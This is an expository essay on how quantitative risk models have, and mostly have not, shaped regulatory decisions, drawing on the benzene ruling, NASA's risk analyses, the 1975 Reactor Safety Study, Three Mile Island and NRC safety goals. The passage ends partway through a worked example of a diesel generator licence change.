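# Why quantitative risk models rarely shape regulatory decisions on emerging technology

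## Risk models and what it means for one to shape a decision

A quantitative risk model is a set of explicit assumptions and calculations that gives the probability or expected size of a harm. Governments commission these models when they regulate things that can hurt many people, whether in one accident or slowly over decades, such as nuclear reactors, industrial chemicals, air pollution, epidemics, greenhouse gases and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The model produces a number, such as the yearly chance of a reactor accident or the number of cancers that a stricter limit on a solvent would prevent. The official who then makes the decision also has a budget, a statute, a deadline and usually a prior opinion. A model can settle the decision or make no difference to it, regardless of how good the model is.

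### Three questions and a worked example

The standard definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer to the first question is a scenario. A scenario, its probability and its consequences form a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

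Suppose a waterworks keeps a tank of chlorine. From maintenance records, an analyst estimates that the valve leaks once in a hundred years, a probability of 0.01 per year. A scrubber should catch the leaking gas, but in tests it fails to start one time in fifty (0.02). The analyst first multiplies the probabilities along each path. A leak that the scrubber misses has a probability of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 per year, or once in 5,000 years. A leak that it catches has a probability of 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 per year. The analyst then assigns damage to each path, say no deaths if the scrubber works and ten if it doesn't. The result is two triplets of scenario, probability and damage. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths and adding the results gives 0.002 expected deaths per year.

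Many people mean the expected toll when they talk about risk, and TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* gives it as an often-used definition. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. A machine that kills one worker every 500 years has the same expected toll as the chlorine tank, but a town might care a good deal which one is nearby. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the whole curve of probability against damage, plus a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst is about the first.

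The example is fragile in two places. The multiplication assumes that the scrubber is as reliable during a real leak as it was in the tests, and an earthquake that cracks the valve may also cut the scrubber's power. The list of scenarios, besides, contains only what somebody thought of. For this Kaplan and Garrick proposed an extra category, "other", with a probability of its own. One piece of evidence for setting it is always available, namely that nothing in the category has happened yet. (This is a little better than a trick, since it forces the analyst to put a figure on ignorance, but the figure is still mostly judgement.)

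They were comfortable with judgement. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials yield and "probability" for a degree of belief, so a shortage of data became the reason to use probability. Many officials have been less comfortable. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, recall that people at NASA often thought such probabilities too subjective to support a decision. The alternative is a qualitative assessment, which, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution (2025), ends in statements like a risk is "small" or is bigger than some other risk.

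### Where a number can enter

Suppose the waterworks regulator now has the figure of 0.0002. It can use the figure to decide whether to write a rule at all, since a small enough risk is a reason to leave the tanks alone. It can also use it to set a limit. If the agency will tolerate one release per tank in 10,000 years, operators have to halve the failure rate of either the valve or the scrubber. The figure can help the agency rank options, such as spending on valves or on scrubbers, and justify its choice to legislators and the public. The agency's lawyers may also have to defend the figure in court, where opponents will examine each assumption behind it.

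These jobs need different things from a model. A ranking can still be right when the probabilities behind it are wrong. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that an early-1990s study of the space shuttle's heat shield traced 85 per cent of the accident risk from tile failure to 15 per cent of the tiles, which gave inspectors an order of priority before each flight. If every probability in that study had been three times too high, the order would have been the same. Setting a limit, however, depends on the absolute value, which a hostile expert may challenge in court.

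### Kinds of use and the counterfactual test

"The model shaped the decision" can mean several things. In instrumental use, the strong sense, a different result would have led to a different decision. In conceptual use, the model changes how officials understand a problem without settling any particular decision, as when the waterworks regulator learns that the scrubber, which nobody had been inspecting, matters as much as the valve. In justificatory use, officials use the model to defend a decision they had already made on other grounds. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) draws the same distinction between supporting a decision and justifying one, and adds that the results of a risk analysis are sometimes not the most important factor in a decision, even when the analysis is sound.

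Only instrumental use of a model passes the counterfactual test, meaning that a different result would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. The test is hard to apply because the decision happens only once, and the people who made it explain it afterwards, when citing a model sounds better than citing a hunch. If the model, the experts' instincts and the minister's wishes all supported the same decision, nobody can tell which of them determined it. A model's influence may also go unrecorded, because an official who sees a discouraging estimate early can drop a proposal before anyone writes it down.

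The test must also specify how large a change in the model's result to consider. The regulator would probably have made the same decision had the chlorine figure been 0.0003, but surely not had it been 0.02. A model may therefore seem to have no influence merely because its result was far from any point at which officials would have changed their decision. Causation can also run in reverse, when officials who know the answer they need choose the inputs that produce it. More convincing evidence therefore comes from results that went against what the decision-makers wanted. A decision rule, which sets in advance the action to take for a given number, also helps because it makes clear, before the result is known, which results would lead to a different action.

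### What the general studies found

Much of the general evidence dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, when American agencies had paid for many computer models and people began asking what had come of them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, identified 519 federally funded models in the Pacific Northwest alone and reviewed 57 of them in detail for *Ways To Improve Management of Federally Funded Computerized Models* (1976). The National Science Foundation published *Federally supported mathematical models* (1975), a book-length survey by Fromm, Hamilton and Hamilton, who were among the sceptics about how well such models suited policy problems.

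In the best-known study of the period, *Models in the Policy Process* (1976), Greenberger, Crenson and Crissey looked at models of city services, the national economy and the whole world. They reported that both model builders and sponsors thought government use of the models had fallen short of expectations, most of all in policy. Walker (1981), at the research organisation RAND, feared that the three would reach the same conclusion five years later, although the models had changed. A 1982 article, also titled *Models in the Policy Process*, judged that two decades of modelling for public policy had not been very successful.

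Two explanations from those years remain convincing. Brewer (1975), in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, found plenty of modeling activity, but model builders and users wanted different things from the models, and users lacked the training to know what they were getting. Andersen (1981), in *Why Mathematical Models of Public Policy Issues Often Don’t Work*, argued that complex models of social processes need five classes of assumptions, at least two of which rest on theory or prior belief rather than observation. Opponents in a political dispute can therefore refuse to accept the forecast as evidence.

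Other work from the same years is far more positive. GAO (1979) surveyed federal agencies about large models of the American economy and found that many agencies used them and that users felt the models improved decisions. *OR Practice—Computer-Based Models for Policy Making*, a set of detailed case studies, found that both macroeconomic models and "microanalytic" ones, which simulate a policy's effects on individual households or firms, had become part of federal policy-making. Demand for the information from bureaucrats and politicians mattered more to the models' success than the means to do the modelling.

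Both sets of findings can be true if a few economic models are used regularly and many others go unused. But the favorable evidence is weaker than it looks. A user's feeling that a model helped doesn't show that a different result would have changed the decision. The case studies cover only successful models, so they cannot show whether unsuccessful ones lacked the same features. Demand from politicians fits justificatory use as well as instrumental use, since a politician who wants support for a position already held also wants a model. Economic forecasts are also easier to check than estimates of rare accidents. A forecast of next year's economy can be compared with next year's data, whereas an estimate of one accident in 10,000 years may never be tested against any data.

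### Benzene: a court asks for a number

Benzene is an industrial solvent and a component of petrol. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, adopted a consensus limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. Evidence then grew that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and in February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

OSHA reasoned that benzene causes cancer in humans and that, because nobody had proved any level of exposure safe, it had to assume every level carried some risk. It read the statute as then requiring the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach, and it judged 1 ppm feasible. This reasoning did not require an estimate of how many workers would fall ill at 10 ppm, and OSHA maintained that the data did not allow one. The direct evidence at such low levels was thin. A Dow Chemical study had found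 three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal. All three men had been exposed to 2 to 9 ppm, but the study did not treat the deaths as proof because the men had probably handled other suspect chemicals.

OSHA's figures showed that the stricter limit would require about $266 million in capital spending, about $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that, and would lower exposures for about 35,000 workers. The cost per protected employee ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in petroleum refining. The only estimate of the health benefit came from the industry, whose witness drew a curve relating dose to disease and concluded that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate.

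In July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that a "safe" workplace need not be risk-free, and that before issuing a standard the agency must find a significant risk that the standard would reduce. The risk had to be "quantified sufficiently" for officials to call it significant in an understandable way. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but wrote that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well lead a reasonable person to act.

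How far the ruling required the agency to calculate risk is open to argument. Stevens said that the requirement was no "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency had "no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm". Only four of the nine justices backed the demand for a finding of significant risk, and only three backed the passage with the two markers. A fifth justice voted against the rule but wrote separately, and four dissented. Chief Justice Burger, who joined Stevens, said of the phrase about sufficient quantification that "precisely what this means is difficult to say". In practice, though, an agency that must show that a significant risk is more likely than not has few ways to do so without estimating the risk numerically.

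The industry's own number might have supported OSHA's case. Two deaths in six years among about 30,000 workers is one death per 90,000 worker-years, or roughly one in 2,000 over a working life of 45 years. That is much nearer to the court's one in a thousand than to its one in a billion. It is an upper figure, because the witness meant two deaths as a maximum and workers who leave early carry less of the risk. OSHA lost because it had built its case so as not to need a model's result, not because a result was too low.

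The benzene test makes a finding of significant risk a precondition for a rule, so a low or missing risk estimate can block a rule, while a high one only permits it. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers, and held that the agency need not also weigh costs against benefits, a question the Court had left open the year before. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor applied the benzene test to mills that process cottonseed. According to a Justice Department brief, the medical experts agreed that the dust there was biologically active and unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers. The Secretary still found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce.

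### NASA: an agency stops calculating

NASA both operated its spacecraft and had to judge their safety. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, it accepted early in the Apollo programme that risk analysis could help in choosing the features of a mission. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that analysts then put the chance of getting a crew to the Moon and back at "less than 5 percent". He writes that the head of the agency felt the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

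Jones, an engineer at NASA, takes both quotations from an earlier account, and the story has clearly been embellished in retelling. NASA's 2002 risk assessment guide introduces it with the words "Legend has it". Accounts also differ on the dates. The magazine *Resources* places the main episode after the 1967 launch-pad fire that killed three astronauts. In its account, NASA's human spaceflight office began to develop numerical safety goals in 1969, but the agency never adopted them. NASA said at the time that managers would not appreciate the uncertainty in the calculations. Another reason became public only after 1986. The early estimates of the chance of disaster were so high that publishing them would have threatened the political survival of the space programme.

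The numbers were also wrong, so suppression may not be the whole explanation. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the analysts had deliberately entered pessimistic failure rates for each subsystem and then combined them. If a spacecraft needs all twenty of its subsystems to work and each is 99 per cent reliable, the mission succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. An analyst who cautiously enters 90 per cent for each gets 12 per cent. The second edition of NASA's guide calls the Apollo values "disappointingly low (and suspect)", which suggests that the agency both disliked the results and doubted them. Nobody can now say how much each motive contributed. By the counterfactual test, however, the estimates did have an effect, since NASA would hardly have given up the method if the figure had been reassuring.

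For the shuttle, NASA relied mainly on listing the ways each part could fail and how serious each failure would be, without estimating probabilities. Probabilities came back into use when the shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a probe carrying plutonium, and somebody had to estimate the chance of an accident. Solid-fuel boosters had failed in about one launch in 40. Jones recounts that NASA "decided to assume" one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000, and that an internal study at its Johnson Space Center used one in 100,000.

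In January 1986 a booster seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that a booster failure rate somewhat below one in 100 might be possible, but one in 1,000 probably was not. NASA officials had replied that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

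NASA then resumed using the method. A 1995 study of all phases of a flight estimated the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at between one in 76 and one in 230, and managers decided to use such analyses as one basis for choosing safety improvements. The shuttle's final record was two losses in 135 flights, or about one in 68, slightly worse than the pessimistic end of that range. NASA now sets thresholds that the estimated risk of crewed missions to the International Space Station must meet.

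Jones blames the Challenger disaster on the Apollo-era decision to stop calculating risk, because it let designers accept a shuttle with no escape system and a crew cabin beside the rockets. This explanation seems too simple, since cost and politics also shaped the design, as Jones himself says. NASA could probably also have overridden a risk estimate made during design, as it did when analysts in a launch study put the booster failure rate at one in 40 and the agency replaced that number with a more reassuring one.

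### Candidate explanations

Benzene, Apollo and the older surveys suggest several conditions under which a model might influence a decision:

- A law or a court obliges officials to use the number.
- A decision rule says in advance what action follows from what result.
- An agency maintains the model and employs people who understand it.
- Data exist against which outsiders can check the output.
- The relevant experts broadly agree on the result.
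- The result arrives before the decision-makers have committed themselves.
- The result fits what they already wanted, in which case the influence may be only apparent.

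## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. For fifteen years it had an alarming estimate of what a reactor accident could do but no believable estimate of how likely one was. In 1972 it hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work out the likelihood. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work while the study was under way and published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. The study was the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of its kind. A PRA lists the accident sequences in an engineered system and computes how often each should occur and what its consequences would be.

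### Why the AEC wanted a probability

Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the problem to a 1957 report, WASH-740. Congress was preparing a law under which the government would help compensate victims of a reactor accident, and it wanted to know how much that could cost. Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote the report. Its worst case was a reactor that lost its coolant while both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, which could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had only a poll of experts on the likelihood of such an accident, and they guessed at something like one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

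In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update. Reactors had become larger, which raised the estimated worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC also wanted to know how likely such an accident was. One contractor, working from scant operating data, could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, based partly on judgement, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in ten thousand trillion. The AEC's regulatory staff thought both estimates useless, and the agency withheld the update.

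That became harder to sustain after engineers realised in 1966 that the molten core of a large reactor might breach the containment building. The case for safety then had to rest on such an accident being very improbable. The AEC also left the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it judged them too unlikely to consider, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence beyond that judgement. By 1973 a lawyer for antinuclear groups was threatening to sue for the release of the unpublished update.

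People inside the AEC wanted different things from Rasmussen. The general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". Saul Levine, who ran it from day to day, wanted a tool for regulators. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, feared any estimate of deaths and told a meeting, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave a rough probability of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The commission approved the full study largely because it thought it knew the answer, although Rasmussen had hardly begun the detailed analysis.

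### From a broken pipe to a count of deaths

About 60 people worked on the study over three years, and it cost roughly $4 million. They analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Surry has pressurised-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. Peach Bottom has boiling-water reactors, in which the water turns to steam in the reactor vessel.

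Each analysis began with an initiating event, a disruption such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. The analysts then drew an event tree, taking the safety systems in the order the plant would need them and splitting the tree at each one into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. A pipe break followed by four systems gives sixteen endings. About half remain after removing those that make no physical sense, such as ones where an electric pump works after the electricity has failed.

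The analysts needed a probability for every branch of an event tree, but few safety systems had failed often enough to provide one. They estimated the missing probabilities with fault trees. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system and traces back the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, until it reaches parts with their own failure records. For instance, safety equipment loses power if either the main current or the separate supply for the controls fails. If each failure has a probability of 0.001, the analyst adds them to get roughly 0.002. The main current fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators are both down, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of those two failures.

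The analysts took the failure rates for pumps, valves and pipes mostly from other industries, including coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, because reactors had too short an operating history. They added rates for mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. For most of the rates, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to find how uncertain the result was.

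To estimate casualties, the team first sorted the accident sequences into nine categories for Surry and five for Peach Bottom, based on how much radioactivity they would release and when. It then combined each release with weather records, census figures for the areas around American reactor sites and an evacuation model. This produced 140,000 combinations, each with a probability and a number of casualties.

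### One sequence worked through

The team's figures for Surry show how the study combined probabilities. Outside power fails about 0.2 times a year. The reactor then shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, and auxiliary pumps have to supply water to remove it. When outside power is lost, these pumps have a 0.00015 probability of failing. The operators can still save the core if outside power returns within about an hour, and the chance that it doesn't is 0.2. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.000006 core melts per year, or about one every 170,000 years.

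In half of these cases, power comes back soon enough to run the equipment that traps radioactivity inside the containment. Otherwise, the containment has a 0.6 chance of bursting under pressure. The probability of a large release by this route is therefore about two in a million per year.

The pump failure probability needs the most care because it depends on whether outside power is available. When it is, the same pumps fail with a probability of only 0.00004, and an analyst who used that figure would underestimate the sequence's probability by a factor of nearly four. The figures differ because some of the pumps depend on the emergency diesels, one of which Surry's two reactors shared. Finding such links was the hardest part of the work. Engineers use the term common-mode or common-cause failure when a single fault disables several components that appear independent.

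### What the team found

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that one core melt would occur per 20,000 reactor-years. The modern equivalent of this figure is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that would damage the nuclear fuel. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, the estimate implied a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Most melts would hurt few people outside the plant, but about one in 170 melts would kill more than ten people within a year. An accident killing 1,000 or more people had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. The worst case calculated, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of one in a billion per reactor per year.

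As the AEC had hoped, the study found that a typical meltdown would do far less harm than the accident in WASH-740, although the worst case was almost as deadly. But the probability of a meltdown was much higher than people in the agency had assumed. The draft of August 1974 put it at one in 17,000, nearly sixty times the usual figure of one in a million. That estimate counts in the study's favour, since a team that only wanted to please its sponsor would hardly have produced it.

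The sources of the risk were unexpected as well. Regulators had built their safety rules around a few severe "design basis" accidents, above all the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. For Surry the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published these estimates for breaks of different sizes:

| Diameter of the break | Breaks per million reactor-years | Resulting core melts per million reactor-years |
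|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

Emergency cooling had about a 2 or 3 per cent chance of failing, whether the break was small or large. Small breaks mattered more because they would happen more often. Human error accounted for a good part of the chance of failure. After the first supply of emergency water had gone in, an operator had to realign the system to recirculate it, and might do this incorrectly. In many of the systems studied, errors in operation, testing and maintenance contributed more to failure than broken hardware did.

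This ranking holds only for the pressurised-water plant. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks of any size contributed little to the risk, which came mainly from routine upsets in which the reactor either failed to shut down quickly or shut down but failed to shed its remaining heat.

One finding was specific enough to act on. At the Surry plant, two valves in series separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from an emergency cooling system built for 600. One valve could fail unnoticed. If the second then failed, the emergency system would burst outside the containment, disabling part of the reactor's emergency cooling and opening a path to the atmosphere. The team estimated the probability of this accident at about four in a million per year, high enough to make it the main contributor to the risk of a large release. It calculated that testing each valve monthly would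 reduce that probability by a factor of about 20.

### The critics and the Lewis review

In the executive summary, the part most people read, the team compared reactors with fires, air crashes and hurricanes, and reported that 100 reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 people in a year as a meteorite was. Wellock attributes the idea to Ramey, who saw its value for public relations. The charts compared well-documented hazards with a calculated one, and they counted only deaths soon after the accident. The second choice matters a lot because, for an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team expected fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, which adds up to thousands. The summary also gave the cancer figures, but in a separate table several pages later.

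The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, attacked the study's handling of quality control. After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study's method sound, a substantial advance and the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities, and urged the NRC to use it more. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. The group was much more critical of how the study had applied the method. They could not tell whether its core-melt estimate was too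 high or too low, because it had probably understated common-cause failures and had given operators no credit for improvising in an accident. They were certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was too small, but declined to offer a better figure.

Lewis and colleagues' most damaging example concerns the control rods that stop the reaction in a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails to go in about once in 10,000 tries, and the study team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴ cubed, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred causes the other two rods to fail as well, it is 10⁻⁶. The team had no means of choosing between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root, which gives 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average of the two numbers is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, some 500 times higher.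 Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the team's method "boggles the mind". They did not think this calculation drove the overall result, but it shows that a precise-looking probability can depend almost entirely on the choice of formula.

They also judged the peer review inadequate, partly because outsiders could hardly follow a calculation through the report. They considered the executive summary a poor description of the study and easy to misuse. Their complaint about the NRC itself, made in September 1978, got less attention. The study had identified small breaks, human error and routine upsets as important sources of risk, but they said the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this.

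### What the NRC withdrew in January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the agency withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It also said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable, although it had described the same estimate as "objective and meaningful" in 1975.

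In their statement, the commissioners told the NRC staff to go on using the study's component parts where the data were good enough, and said they supported "the extended use" of PRA in regulatory decisions. The statement therefore doesn't support the common description of it as a repudiation of the study, or the agency historian's claim that PRA was then "dead". The accompanying instructions, in Chilk (1979), *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, allowed staff to use the technique to rank accident sequences and compare designs. Staff could use it for the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis. They could not make the study's probabilities the main basis of any regulatory decision. Anyone who compared reactors with other hazards had to state how uncertain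 the figures were.

The NRC therefore kept the uses that depend on relative size and restricted those that depend on absolute values. This was a sensible reading of the review in principle, but its effect within the agency may have been different. Thomas Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled a "chilling effect on the staff", according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the NRC's blog.

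The withdrawal left few decisions to undo. In December 1978 NRC staff had searched their files for every use of the study in licensing, and Stephen Lewis, a lawyer for the agency, later sent the results to an appeal board (Lewis 1979). They found many references to the study but only two cases that relied on its absolute risk figures. One was a draft comparison of the health effects of coal and nuclear power. The other was a proposed target for accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should. For that target, the staff had used the study's core-melt estimate as a benchmark and recommended a limit of one in a million per year, ten times looser than the informal goal they had worked with around 1970. The estimate seems to have influenced the limit, but the limit was still only a proposal and the staff were already reconsidering it.

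In most other cases the staff used the study as justification, to illustrate or confirm what they already thought. For example, when an adviser worried that a plant's backup batteries and control circuits might all fail together, the staff calculated that this would add less than one per cent to the study's core-melt figure and concluded that existing protection was adequate. The head of reactor regulation called this use of the study cautious and prudent, but at least one colleague argued that reliance on it had contributed to faulty decisions.

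### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted, though the containment held. The accident was in effect a small break in the cooling system made worse by human error, and admirers of WASH-1400 have said ever since that the study predicted it.

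This is fair as a claim about the kind of accident. The team had ranked small losses of coolant above large ones and had stressed operators' mistakes, when the rules centred on a large pipe breaking. The details match less closely. In its small-break sequences, the team emphasised operators failing to realign the cooling system later on, whereas at Three Mile Island they throttled pumps that were working. The team's event trees also made no allowance for partial melting, since a core either survived or melted completely.

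The claim is weakest on frequency. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time is about 1.5 per cent. If the true rate was five times higher, at the edge of the study's stated range, the chance is still only about 7 per cent. The NRC might have been unlucky, so one accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it is at least mild evidence that the estimate was too low or, as the reviewers had said, the range too narrow. The study therefore gained its reputation from an event that fitted its ranking of dangers much better than its estimate of melt frequency.

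The final report, with its warning, had been in print for more than three years when the accident happened. Nobody knows whether the NRC would have prevented the accident by shifting its attention to small breaks and operator training in 1975, but six months before the accident, the reviewers judged that it had not shifted enough.

The official inquiries that followed called for more use of risk assessment, and PRA regained favor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by 1982 its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered the method important to licensing reviews, safety requirements, new designs and priorities for research and inspection. His account deserves some discount because he was describing his own agency's practice, and he was addressing the method more than the 1975 figures.

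The study's influence up to then was mainly conceptual. It changed which accidents engineers and regulators worried about, though it took an accident that wrecked a reactor to make the change last. The best candidate for instrumental use is the pair of valves at Surry. Lewis and colleagues reported in 1978 that the plants with that arrangement had already dealt with the problem, which they probably would not have done if the study team had found the risk trivial. The AEC had wanted the study for its estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident, but that number had no comparable effect. The NRC also had no decision rule yet for responding to a given core damage frequency, and it adopted formal safety goals only in 1986.

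## Risk numbers in American reactor licensing since 1986

In August 1986 the NRC issued its final policy statement on safety goals, which set out how much risk it would accept from a nuclear plant. According to an NRC history, the agency issued a first version in 1983 and evaluated it before settling on the final one. Over the next twelve years the NRC built a procedure around the goals, and plant owners began to use probabilistic risk assessments to get their licence conditions changed.

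### What a thousandth comes to

The NRC's safety goals start from the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. Two objectives, both quoted in full in an NRC summary, quantify this principle. For an average person in the vicinity of a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people living near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

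In the 1980s, accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year, a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The first objective is a thousandth of that, 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. Cancer killed about one in 500 each year (2 × 10⁻³), so the second objective is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000.

The objectives limit the risk to a typical person living near a plant. The first covers people within about a mile, and if 2,000 people live there, a yearly risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ each means one death in a thousand years. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, mistakenly applied the 0.1 per cent limit to the whole country. It took 0.1 per cent of the 95,644 accidental deaths in the United States in 1997 and concluded that the NRC would tolerate about 95 deaths a year from nuclear accidents. The critique still has some merit. The objectives don't limit the total number of deaths,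 so a plant in open farmland and a plant upwind of a city can both pass. They also leave out land that people have to abandon.

Checking a plant against these objectives takes a lot of work. A Level 1 PRA estimates the risk of core damage, Level 2 follows the radioactive material out of the containment, and only Level 3 estimates the harm to people outside. Most owners did just the first two levels. Regulators therefore adopted substitute benchmarks that don't require Level 3. These were a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year and a "large early release" frequency of one in 100,000. A large early release is one big and fast enough to kill people nearby before they can leave.

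The stand-ins are valid only if an accident would pose a small enough risk to the average person nearby. If large early releases happen at 10⁻⁵ per year, the first objective is met as long as each release gives that person no more than a 5 per cent chance of dying in it (5 × 10⁻⁷ divided by 10⁻⁵). If core damage happens at 10⁻⁴ per year, the second is met as long as each accident gives that person no more than a 2 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. NRC analysts have generally thought that large water-cooled reactors meet both conditions easily. A new kind of reactor would need its own calculation.

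None of these numbers was a legal limit. According to White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the NRC has consistently used them to inform its decisions and never as requirements. But the agency also included them in its guidelines for judging whether a new demand on existing plants is worth its cost, which made them more important than their legal status suggests.

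### From five plants to all of them

A goal is of little use without credible estimates to compare with it, and in 1986 the best-known estimates were still the ones the NRC had disowned in 1979. The agency replaced them in 1990 with NUREG-1150, a study of five plants: Surry and Peach Bottom again, along with Sequoyah in Tennessee, Zion in Illinois and Grand Gulf in Mississippi.

The main advance was in the treatment of uncertainty, which the Lewis review had criticized most harshly. Nobody had good data on how a containment building behaves while a core melts inside it. For such questions, NUREG-1150 used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from panels of specialists where data are lacking, and carried the spread of their answers through to the final results. It also estimated deaths and cancers, so the results could be compared directly with the safety goals.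 All five plants met the goals for accidents that begin inside the plant. The ranges were wide, partly because the experts disagreed, but they gave a more honest account of the uncertainty than the old factor of five either way.

In 1988 the NRC asked every owner to examine its plant for weaknesses. The owners could choose the method and, as Lochbaum recounts, all of them chose a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). By the mid-1990s every American plant therefore had its own risk model and staff who knew how to run it.

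In a policy statement that followed in 1995, the NRC said it would use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its existing rules. Those rules were built around design-basis accidents and are what engineers call deterministic. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short NRC history, explains that designers equipped a plant to survive each listed accident without calculating how often it would happen. The policy statement left these rules in place, along with defence in depth, the practice of having several independent barriers so that no single failure releases radiation.

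### A longer outage for a diesel generator

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC published in 1998, tells owners how to use a PRA when they ask for a change to their licence. It sorts requests by how much they would raise the core damage frequency:

| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very small. Eligible even without a calculated total for the plant, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
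| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Small. Eligible if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Normally not accepted |

A parallel set of bands, each ten times stricter, covers large early releases.

A hypothetical plant has two emergency diesel generators. Its licence lets it run for three days with one of them out of service, after which it must shut down. The owner wants ten days, so that mechanics can overhaul a diesel without stopping the reactor. The plant's core damage frequency is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. When the analyst reruns the model with one diesel unavailable, the frequency doubles to 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant runs an extra risk of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year while a diesel is out.

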